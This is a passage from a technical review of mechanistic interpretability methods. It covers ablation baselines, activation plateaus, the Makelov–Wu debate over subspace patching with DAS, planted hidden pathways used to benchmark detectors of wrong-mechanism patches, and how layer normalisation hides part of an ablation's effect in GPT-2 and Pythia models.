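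The gap is also large for circuits. With 1,000 edges, the best IOI circuit that Li and Janson found had a 62% lower loss under optimal ablation than under mean ablation, and 88% lower than under resampling. With averages, resampling or matched prompts, smaller circuits found by automatic search had 84% to 85% lower loss than the hand-made IOI circuit. Under optimal ablation, the best automatic circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method because the hand-made circuit came from careful study of the model. Their argument assumes that this circuit is largely right, which is what a faithfulness test is supposed to establish.

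They also repeated the search for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's token vectors with an optimised constant instead of adding noise. The constant removed more information, lowering the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 8.7%, while noise lowered it to 12.3%. It also separated the layers more clearly. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average. Under noise, the highest recovery was 20.2%, and the same middle groups recovered 7.0%. Noise therefore does not always make a result look sharper, since it produced a stronger peak than matched prompts for MLP layers but a weaker one than an optimised constant for attention layers.

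The main objection to optimal ablation is that the least damaging constant may make the model do the task in a way it normally does not. Li and Janson acknowledge this but think it unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. The backup name movers are a reason to doubt this, since GPT-2 small evidently keeps spare heads for the IOI task. The risk is greater for whole circuits than for single components, because the search adjusts the constants for all ablated components together with the choice of edges, roughly 100,000 numbers in GPT-2 small. A low loss then shows that the circuit can do the task with the help of those constants, but it doesn't establish that the model normally does it that way.

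The method also does not remove all spoofing. If a component always sends a strong, exact signal about the input, later layers may not treat any value as "unknown".

### How far an activation can move before the output changes

Most replacements produce unnatural states, so their effect depends on how models respond to such states. In an *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) shifted the residual stream of GPT-2 small near the start of the network, at the last of ten tokens. When they moved from a natural activation in a random direction, the output hardly changed at first, a flat stretch they call an activation plateau. The output changed immediately when they started from a random point instead. The typical distance between two natural activations was about 50, so replacing one with another is a large move, and a plateau around the original value gives little assurance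 that the exchange will be harmless.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved an activation in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on another. They found large stable regions in which the output hardly changes, with dissimilar prompts in different regions. Untrained models had no such regions, and the boundaries sharpened with training and model size. A line between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of neurons switched on or off along the way. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, likewise report that the output changes very little for most of the way and jumps suddenly somewhere in the middle.

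This is a problem for using averages as replacements. The average of two activations is halfway between them, which may be close to the jump, where a small difference in the replacement has a large effect. An average over many prompts is not necessarily near a jump, but it is not guaranteed to be on a plateau either.

The direction of a change matters as well as its size. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested six open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated activations without changing their length and recorded how far they could go before later activations changed by a set amount. Some directions corresponded to concepts, such as wealth or gender, and others were mixtures of two concepts. They described the results with the equation

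s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ = 1

where s₁ and s₂ are the amounts of change along the two directions, each as a fraction of the amount that would be enough alone. If only the overall size of a change matters, p is 2. For wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, p was 2.4. An equal mixture of two such directions has to be √2 × 2^(−1/p) times as large as a change along one of them, which is 1.00 for p = 2 and 1.06 for p = 2.4. The model was thus slightly more sensitive to the concepts than to their mixture. Random directions gave values close to 2.

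Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the plateaus as a sign that models suppress noise while preserving meaningful signals. They acknowledge other possible causes, such as general robustness acquired in training or a mechanism that returns slightly unnatural activations to the natural range. The most sensitive directions they tried had about 70 times the effect of the least sensitive ones, by one measure of the output. Two replacements at the same distance from the original value can therefore change the output by very different amounts.

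### Errors of sparse autoencoders

Differences between directions also explain a misleading result about sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The sum never matches the original exactly, so replacing the activation with it is an intervention. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which Gurnee made this replacement at an early layer. It changed the model's predictions more than a random change of the same size did, which seemed to show that the autoencoder's errors were unusually harmful.

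Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with a better baseline. Their random changes followed the covariance of real activations, so they were largest in the directions in which real activations vary most. The autoencoder's errors changed the output about as much as these more realistic changes of the same size, so they no longer looked unusually harmful.

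*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a linear formula can predict about half of a sparse autoencoder's error vector from the original activation, so a change in a uniformly random direction was a poor match for these errors.

Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in Heimersheim's earlier result that moving an activation towards another natural one seemed to affect the output more than moving it in a random direction. The direction towards the other activation is that activation minus the original, so moving along it also removes part of the original. Heimersheim has since added a note to the interim report expressing less confidence in the result.

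### When an unnatural state does no harm

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common methods move activations from their natural distribution. One adds the average difference between two classes of input, another substitutes a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and the third swaps learned combinations of activations between prompts. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. The researchers stress that this does not invalidate the methods.

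Many departures from the activations a model normally produces make no difference to the rest of the network. If the next layer reads only the sum of two activations, changing them from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5) has no effect on it, even if the model never produces the second pair. In general, if W is the layer's weight matrix and v is a change with Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh for any activation h. Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. The change in the example does not affect a claim about the layer's output, but it can undermine a claim about how much each activation contributes to the sum, because the contributions have gone from 1 and 1 to 1.5 and 0.5.

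Li and Janson reach a compatible view. They argue that an unnatural value introduces no false information if later layers treat it like the original, but that a natural value can do so if it belongs to another input. Staying close to natural activations reduces the risk but does not guarantee a sound result. Grant and colleagues admit that they have no general way to identify harmful departures. A change that has no effect on the tested prompts may still alter the output in other contexts, so they advise researchers to report how far their interventions depart from natural activations and to test them in varied contexts.

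### A rule for choosing and reporting

The replacement value should depend on the claim being tested. To show that a component carries a particular detail, such as which name occurs twice, a researcher should take the replacement from a matched prompt that differs only in that detail. If no such prompt exists, the component's average activation over a large, published set of prompts from the task is a reasonable substitute. An optimised constant, fitted on one set of prompts and tested on another, is the best choice for finding out how well the model could do without a component's information. Zeros suit the broader question of whether the behaviour depends on the component at all, and noise is a last resort.

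When a researcher reports results under two values, the second should be likely to err in a different way from the first, because some disagreements are informative:

- **Zeros do damage but averages do not:** the component may supply something that is the same on all the prompts, or zero itself may be misleading.
- **Resampling does much more damage than an optimised constant:** most of the damage probably comes from the other prompt's details. If the loss rises by 0.30 with resampling and by 0.05 with the constant, the missing information explains at most a sixth of the first figure, unless the constant has brought an unused mechanism into play.
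- **Noise and matched prompts point to different layers:** the matched result is the better guide, provided that the prompts differ in the detail under study.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of language models during training, tests two replacements for the residual stream at the second mention of a name. One is the state from a prompt that has a different name there, and the other is a random vector of the same length. Both remove the original state, but only the first brings in another name, so comparing them helps separate the effect of the new name from that of the disruption. Given Lee and Heimersheim's correction, a random vector with the covariance of natural activations would be a fairer control than one drawn equally from all directions.

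## Checking that a successful patch uses the model's own pathway

Even a patch from a well-matched prompt can produce the predicted answer through a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary inputs. The risk is greatest when a researcher replaces only part of an activation, because the result mixes activations from two prompts.

### Patching one direction, and learning which

An attention head or MLP layer usually carries several kinds of information at once, and much evidence suggests that models store a piece of information along a direction in the space of activations, which need not line up with any single neuron. Subspace patching replaces only the part of an activation that lies along chosen directions. For a single direction v of length 1, it changes the activation h into

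h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

where h′ is the activation on the other prompt. The products v · h and v · h′ measure how far each activation extends along v. Everything at right angles to v keeps its value.

The researcher still has to find v. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns it from examples. The researcher first writes a small causal model of the task, with a variable that the network might represent, such as which of two names comes first in a sentence. For each pair of prompts, this model gives the answer that should result if the variable took its value from the second prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts v, with the network's weights fixed, until patching along v makes the network give that answer.

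For variables that need several dimensions, DAS learns an invertible matrix W and computes z = Wh for both prompts. It then swaps the coordinates of z that belong to the variable and converts the result back with W⁻¹. The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of new prompt pairs on which the patched network gives the predicted answer.

The training rewards only the output, so it can find any direction that produces the right answer, even one the model doesn't normally use. Limiting the search to linear maps reduces this freedom, since Sutter and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map can align any network with any algorithm.

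### An ignored direction joined to a dormant one

For a patch along v to work, the two prompts must differ along v, and a change along v must affect the output. A direction that the model uses has both properties. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that v can also have both if it combines two unrelated directions. Activations along the first, causally disconnected direction differ between the prompts, but later layers don't use it. Changing activations along the second, dormant direction could change the output, but they are nearly the same on all ordinary prompts.

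Suppose an activation is (−3, 0) on the first prompt and (3, 0) on the second, and later layers read only the second coordinate. Patching either coordinate alone does nothing, because later layers don't read the first and the second is 0 on both prompts. Patching the first run along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2 replaces its component along v, which is −3/√2, with the second run's, which is 3/√2. This adds (6/√2)v = (3, 3) to the activation and gives (0, 3). The patch has moved half of the difference in the unread coordinate into the coordinate that later layers read, which now has a value that no ordinary prompt produces.

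MLP layers leave plenty of room for this. Each one in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and an output matrix turns their activations into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. The matrix therefore has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, and changing the activations along those dimensions has no effect on the layer's output.

One test is to split v into the part in the null space and the remainder, then patch along the remainder alone. If the effect largely disappears, the patch depended on a difference that the model does not use.

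Makelov and colleagues applied the test to the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The signal from the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) to the name movers in layers 9 and 10 mostly gives the position, first or second, of the name to avoid. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search two places between these groups of heads for a direction that carries this signal: the neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which contributes little to the task, and the residual stream just after that layer. They measured how much of the logit difference each patch removed on average. At 100% the model has no preference between the two names, and above 100% it favours the wrong one.

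| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name movers do not read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the MLP direction had a large effect, even though patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Removing the null-space part eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect, while the residual stream direction kept almost all of its effect. The residual stream direction also closely resembled the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive (cosine similarity 0.78, against about 0.03 for random directions), and the S-inhibition heads write to it.

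The strongest evidence against the MLP direction is a control in which the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random numbers. They could still find a direction among its neurons, and that direction had an even larger effect. Such a direction evidently does not depend on anything the layer has learned.

They found the same pattern in factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, they used DAS on 40 pairs of facts to find MLP directions that changed a completion such as "Paris" to "Rome". The directions worked in many layers, but they stopped working when their null-space parts were removed, and patching the entire MLP layer had a negligible effect. They also proved that a patch of this kind can be reproduced by a small edit to the layer's output weights. An edit can therefore use a dormant direction to insert a false fact in a layer that never stored the true one. This may explain why Hase and colleagues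 found that tracing facts to layers was almost no help in choosing where to edit them.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The layer receives the signal, so its activations differ between the two cases, including along directions in the null space. It can also write to any direction in the residual stream, including the one the later component reads. These two facts are enough to construct a direction that seems to carry the signal, even though some of these layers probably take no part in the task.

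Alternatively, the layer may contain two real signals that normally cancel each other out, and the patch may change only one of them. Makelov and colleagues cannot rule this out, and they concede that it is hard to say what the true explanation of a network would be. However, they doubt that near-perfect cancellation is common.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and see the results as ordinary facts about how networks spread information over many neurons. The inputs and earlier layers determine the directions in which activations vary, and there is no reason to expect these to exclude directions that the next layer ignores. A direction that the model uses may therefore have a large null-space component, and a test that penalises this can reject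 a correct explanation.

They illustrate this with a tiny network that Makelov and colleagues had used as an example. It turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output is x and the third value carries the signal. When the input is 1, patching in the third value from a run with an input of 5 changes the output to 5. Patching instead along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first value, which the output ignores, with the dormant second value, gives the hidden values (3, 2, 1) and the same output of 5.

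Wu and colleagues apply the null-space test to the third value, whose direction is (0, 0, 1). They split this direction into a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remaining part raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. The direction therefore seems to fail the test, even though it is the one direction that everyone agrees is right.

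However, the 20% depends on the vector's length. Subspace patching uses directions of length 1, and the remaining part is shorter. Rescaling it to length 1 gives about (0, 0.89, 0.45), and the patch then has its full effect, an output of 5. This contradicts a footnote in the reply, according to which rescaling would make the loss larger. The supposedly illusory direction also keeps its full effect after rescaling, because a network with a single output has only one direction outside the null space. Both directions therefore pass the test, so the example shows neither that the test works nor that it rejects correct explanations.

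The geometric argument doesn't depend on the example. The two sides also agree that rotating the three hidden values would make the illusory direction look natural and the other direction look contrived. Makelov and colleagues answer that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix the neurons of an MLP layer with the residual stream. Calling the direction illusory therefore assumes that components such as MLP layers are meaningful units of explanation. This assumption is plausible because components usually have quite different roles.

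Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from language models. Patching the MLP direction in the IOI task flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. In earlier work on a larger model, they had seen interchange accuracies of around 85%. They add that a patch can remove a large share of the logit difference without changing the model's behaviour. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half of the logit difference is gone.

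The model in that example can barely choose between the names, but GPT-2 small typically favours the right name by a logit difference of 3.5. Losing 46.7% of that difference lowers the odds from about 33 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a lot for one component, since three such components would change the answer. The measure therefore detects a real effect, but it does not show that the model's choice depends on this direction.

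The objection to the factual recall experiment is harder to answer. In that experiment, the researchers trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that this only requires finding a direction that returns the second prompt's answer. Such a direction reveals little about how the model stores facts and would probably not work for other facts. The 2024 conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, which Geiger co-wrote, partly accepts this and says that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Overfitting cannot explain the IOI result, because the researchers tested the IOI direction on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates.

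When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on the IOI task themselves, their interchange accuracy was 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP neurons. Both sides would therefore look for the signal in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching there in general, because everything that earlier components send to later layers at that token position passes through it. They also advise checking which components write to the direction and which read it, since a good output score is not enough.

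### When an unnatural state does harm

A patched residual stream can still be in a state that later layers have never received. Swapping individual coordinates easily produces such a state, as the disc example showed. Grant and colleagues prove this by supposing that every swap between two natural states gives another natural state. Repeated swaps could then build any combination of naturally occurring coordinate values, so the natural region would have to include every such combination, which is true of a box but not of a disc.

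Departures from natural activations in real models have been measured with the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into another. DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model produced unnatural activations even though its interchange accuracy was high.

Such a departure can be harmless even when it involves variables that the model uses. Suppose two variables normally rise and fall together, and later layers use only the sign of the second. Swapping a small positive value of the second into a state where the first is large creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same. This does not affect a claim about which directions carry the two variables. The departure is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

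Grant and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, and three units:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. The average class A state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average class B state is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the mean difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to a class B state should change the state to class A.

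| State | Inputs | Units 1, 2 and 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

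Both patches change the answer to A. In case 1 the whole score comes from unit 3, which is zero in every natural state, so the patch's success is not evidence of how the network normally recognises class A. In case 2 the inputs are also unnatural, but the three units have exactly the values of a natural class A state, so the network behaves normally from that layer on.

As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched state to the nearest point between natural class A states. In both cases this point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which has a score of 0, so the patch no longer works. They take this to confirm that the original effect came from the unnatural state. But the safeguard also rejects the patch in case 2, where the units were in a natural state. The point it moves to is the average of the two class A states, which the network does not classify as class A, so a point between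 natural states need not be natural.

A hidden pathway can also change behaviour only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, class A's score is unit 1 plus unit 2 plus half of unit 3, class B's is always 0.25, and a new class C's is unit 3 plus k minus 1, where k is a number from the context. The patched state of case 1 gives A a score of 0.25, which ties with B, and the network resolves ties in favour of A. The patch also lowers the value k must exceed for C to win from 1.25 to 0.75. An experimenter who tests the patch only with k at 0.5 would see it work as intended and miss that C wins at 0.9.

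To keep patched states closer to natural ones, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS training loss:

½‖ĥ − c‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, c)

Here ĥ is the patched activation, and c is the average of natural activations in which the variables have the values the patch is supposed to produce. The term is small when ĥ is close to c and points in the same direction. On the 7-billion-parameter model, giving this term a small weight brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy.

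On artificial data with ten classes, they also tried a version of the term that applies only to the directions DAS has assigned to a variable. Training on this term alone reduced the earth mover's distance along those directions from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. The resulting directions also worked better on classes held out of training. However, the method penalises harmless departures as well as harmful ones.

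### Planting hidden pathways to test the detectors

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which successful patches rely on a hidden pathway, so there is no way to tell whether a detector works. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solve this by adding hidden pathways to four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

ReLU(u · x − b)

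where x is the input to a later MLP layer, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly more than the largest value of u · x on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit is therefore zero on all of these prompts and becomes active only when an intervention pushes x further along u than they do. Its output then pushes the model towards one of the answers or towards some unrelated word.

In one of two tasks, the model chooses "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that". The researchers patched the residual stream in several ways, 1,500 times in each of hundreds of set-ups, and repeated each run with the planted units switched off. If a patch produced the intended answer only with the units on, it had relied on them instead of the model's own pathway.

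They then tested whether various detectors could pick out these cases among all successful patches. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

The distance between a patched activation and the nearest natural ones does not reliably show whether a successful patch used the model's own pathway. On the gender task, the AUROC of this distance was between 0.21 and 0.46, depending on the model and the kind of pathway, so patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were typically closer to natural activations than patches that succeeded through the right one. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change is enough to change the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism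 often needs a larger one. Reversing the score would not make it reliable, because the AUROC was close to 0.5 on the verb task in the two Pythia models. In a separate test on a small artificial classifier, a distance threshold that caught 90% of the harmful departures from natural activations also flagged at least 93% of the harmless ones.

Their own detector looks at what happens after the patch. It works as follows:

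1. Run the model on natural prompts. For every MLP neuron in the later layers, record the range of its activations at the last token, separately for each answer. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1% at either end.
2. Apply the patch, and note the answer and the logit difference in its favour.
3. Apply the patch again, but force every later neuron that leaves the range for that answer back to the edge of the range. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives the corrected output of the earlier ones.
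4. Divide the loss in the logit difference by the median size of the logit difference on natural prompts. If the difference has grown instead, the score is 0.

Suppose a patch gives the new answer a lead of 3.0, which falls to 0.6 when the neurons are held in range. If a typical natural lead is 2.0, the score is (3.0 - 0.6) / 2.0, or 1.2. The test distinguishes the two cases in Grant and colleagues' network. In case 1, holding unit 3 in range removes the whole effect, because the unit is always 0 in natural class A states. In case 2, every unit is already within its range, so nothing changes.

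Liu and Chen planted four kinds of pathway. The ranges below cover all four models and both tasks.

| What the planted pathway drives | AUROC of distance to nearest natural activations | AUROC of clamping test | AUROC of clamping after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| New units that are otherwise silent | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| One existing neuron | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
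| 64 existing neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| 128 existing neurons, each kept within its natural range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores for the silent units are little evidence that the clamping test works, because clamping such a unit to its natural value of zero is the same as switching it off, and the researchers also used switching off to decide which cases were positive. For the same reason, the results for one neuron and for 64 neurons are closer to a best case than to an estimate of how the test would do on an unknown pathway. The scores are also averages over set-ups that were each scored separately. When the researchers pooled the successes on the gender task in GPT-2 small, the test's AUROC for these three kinds of pathway was only 0.68 to 0.77.

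The test fails on the fourth kind in most models because only the combination of activations is unnatural. When every neuron stays within its own range, clamping changes nothing. Liu and Chen therefore tried first projecting each layer's activations onto the space spanned by similar natural ones, which can remove an unusual combination. This raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on the verb task in Qwen2.5-7B. On the gender task, the AUROC remained close to chance, at 0.57 in GPT-2 small and 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B.

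### Training finds the planted route

A researcher who picks a patch by hand may find a hidden pathway by chance, but DAS searches for whatever changes the answer. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the three easily visible kinds of pathway and counted the successes in which the planted units supplied more than half of the final lead. On the gender task, these made up 81% to 100% of all successes, depending on the model and the pathway. On the verb task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small, where the natural signal is strong, but reached 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. The planted units were powerful by design, so these figures show what training does when an easy shortcut exists, not how often ordinary models contain one.

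The researchers also blocked the natural route as far as they could by training DAS only on directions orthogonal to both the 32 main directions in which natural activations vary and the direction it had found in the unmodified model. On the gender task, DAS still changed 8% to 26% of the answers, and at least three quarters of these successes depended mainly on planted pathways. Success in a restricted part of the activation space is therefore weak evidence that the model keeps the information there.

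In GPT-2 small, Liu and Chen applied the idea of the downstream test during training by adding a penalty to the DAS loss for pushing later MLP activations away from those that normally accompany the intended answer. The penalty was enough for training to produce a patch that used a natural pathway when one was available. On the gender task, with the three visible kinds of pathway, the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways dropped from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

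The penalty helped restricted DAS much less. It lowered the success rate, in one case from 66% to 17%, but planted pathways still dominated in at least 92% of the remaining successes. Nobody has yet tested the penalty on a larger model.

### Hidden pathways in unmodified models

Liu and Chen also ran the clamping test on the four models without planted units, adding the IOI task for all except Pythia-1.4B. They counted the successful patches that scored above 1, meaning that activity outside the natural ranges supplied more than a typical natural lead. For patches of the whole activation, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successful patches scored above 1 in any model or task.

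Restricted DAS is a harder case, but in most models it gave the same result. When it excluded only the main direction of variation and the ordinary DAS direction, it succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples in Pythia-6.9B, depending on the task. None of these 2,232 successes scored above 1. This supports Wu and colleagues' argument that a patch can work outside the most obvious directions because the model's own signal extends beyond them.

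Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On the verb task, 49 of 154 successes scored above 1 with one main direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four excluded, or about 30% in both cases. On the gender task, the share was 12% to 14%. All of these cases came from patches at the last token in layer 20, where ordinary DAS produced only 2 such cases in 808 successes. Excluding 32 directions on the verb task reduced the share to 2 of 55 successes, so the 30% does not apply to restricted DAS in general. The patches pushed normally active neurons beyond their usual range and did not depend on silent ones.

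Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because nobody can switch off an unknown pathway to confirm that it caused the answer. Clamping may also exaggerate the dependence, since later layers can respond to the clamping itself.

The low figures for ordinary patches also call for caution, because the test can miss wrong-mechanism successes. When the researchers applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways, it flagged 80% to 94% of these successes for the three visible kinds of pathway, but at most 2.6% for the kind that keeps every neuron in its range. The test also ignores attention heads and all token positions except the last, and in the two largest models it covers only about every second later MLP layer. It would not count a pathway that supplies less than a full typical lead, even if that pathway decides the answer.

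These results also do not settle the dispute over MLP layers, because Liu and Chen patched only the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues recommend as safer. A patch within an MLP layer's neuron activations still needs the null-space test, and its result should be reported alongside the effect of patching the whole layer.

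## Separating the effect of layer normalisation

Ablating a component usually changes the size of the residual stream, and layer normalisation then rescales what every other component contributes. A researcher who measures only the total effect can't tell whether later components or the rescaling made up for the loss.

### One divisor for all components

For a residual stream vector x with d entries, the two common kinds of normalisation are:

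LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β, where σ = √(Σ(xᵢ − μ)² / d + ε)

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / σ, where σ = √(Σxᵢ² / d + ε)

Here μ is the average of the entries, γ and β are learned vectors, ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) explains that one can merge μ, γ and β into the weights of neighbouring layers. The two kinds then differ very little, and only the division by σ, the normalisation scale, remains.

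The logit of the right answer is u · (c₁ + c₂ + …) / S plus a constant, where c₁, c₂, … are the component outputs, u is the unembedding direction for that answer, and S is the final normalisation scale. Each output is a separate term in the sum, but S depends on all of them.

For example, let c₁ be (3, 0) and c₂ be (0, 4), and let the unembedding read only the second entry. If, for simplicity, normalisation just divides the sum of the two vectors by its length, which is 5, the logit is 4/5, or 0.8. Removing c₁ reduces the length to 4 and raises the logit by a quarter, to 1.0, even though c₁ has no direct effect on the logit.

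### A head with nothing after it

In some models, including the Pythia family, the attention heads and the MLP of each layer read the same input. A head in the last layer is then followed only by the final normalisation, and Rushing and Nanda use this case to work out what the division does. Let r be the final residual stream, Δh the change in the head's output, and S and S′ the scales before and after the ablation. Leaving out the constant, the logits are:

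logit before = u · r / S

logit after = u · (r + Δh) / S′ = (S/S′) × (logit before + ΔDE)

ΔDE stands for u · Δh / S, the change in the head's direct effect at the original scale. Subtracting the first line from the second gives:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

The first term is the change in the original logit, which is positive when that logit is positive and the residual stream has shrunk. The second term is the loss one would expect, slightly rescaled.

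Suppose the logit is 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15, or 0.30, and the second is 1.02 × −0.5, or −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.50, so normalisation offsets 58% of the loss even though no component has responded. At a ratio of about 1.034 the logit would not fall, and at higher ratios removing a helpful head would raise it.

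The hidden amount is (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE), so it depends on how much of the measured quantity is left without the head. In the invented model with a logit difference of 3.5, removing head A's direct effect of 2.0 leaves 1.5, so a ratio of 1.02 hides only 0.03 of the loss. But Rushing and Nanda note that two tokens' logits can be 10 or more apart, in which case the same ratio changes the difference by about 0.2. This is noticeable because a single head's direct effect rarely reaches 4.

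The final rescaling multiplies all logits by the same positive number so, constants aside, it can't change which token has the highest logit. It can therefore change probabilities and losses but leaves accuracy largely unaffected.

Whether the stream shrinks depends on the direction of the removed output h. Removing h from the stream r leaves a squared length of |r|² − 2r · h + |h|², which is smaller than |r|² if 2r · h is greater than |h|². Rushing and Nanda expect this to be common because components' outputs often point in similar directions, especially on tokens where the head strongly supports the right answer. A resampled output from unrelated text is unlikely to point the same way as the rest of the stream, so it doesn't restore the lost length.

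### How much of the loss it hides

Rushing and Nanda tested this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using a million tokens of the kind of text the model was trained on. They kept the 2% of tokens on which the head had the largest direct effect. S/S′ was greater than 1 on 90.66% of these tokens when they resampled the head's output, 98.75% when they replaced it with its average, and 100% when they replaced it with zeros. They chose this head because it shows the effect well. The percentages measure how often the stream shrank, but not by how much.

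For another head in the same layer, replacing the output with zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token. No other component comes after this head, so only layer normalisation's division can explain the rise. In GPT-2 small, zeros changed the scale more than averages or resampled values did for one last-layer head, but all three had similar effects for another.

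When other components follow the ablated head, the calculation must also account for changes in their effects. Rushing and Nanda took the self-repair, the part of the lost direct effect that the rest of the model makes up, and subtracted the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers. They attributed the remainder to the final normalisation. On the top 2% of tokens, this remainder averaged around 30% of the ablated head's direct effect in many layers of several models.

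The 30% is a rough figure, partly because Rushing and Nanda capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100. Suppose the direct effects on three tokens are 0.5, 2.0 and 2.0, and rescaling restores 0.6, 0.1 and −0.1. The capped percentages are 100%, 5% and 0%, which average 35%, but rescaling restored only 0.6 of the 4.5 lost in total, or 13%. Without the cap, extreme values on a few tokens dominate the average. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that the figure may partly reflect rescaling exceeding the whole direct effect in 30% of cases, and they advise treating it as a sign that self-repair through rescaling exists. In places they also call it a share of the self-repair, although their calculation divides by the direct effect.

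Measurements based on the logit difference give lower figures. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) zeroed or weakened the heads that retrieve the right name in the IOI task, removing about 0.8 logits of direct effect in each of six Pythia models. The final normalisation accounted for 15% of the loss in the 410-million-parameter model and between 1% and 7% in the five larger ones. In GPT-2 XL, it accounted for at most 0.21 logits, and it slightly increased the damage when they ablated more than about 140 heads. The formula predicts these lower figures because the logit difference in the Pythia models was only about 4 to 5. Gupta and colleagues also divided one average by another, which avoids the problem with capping.

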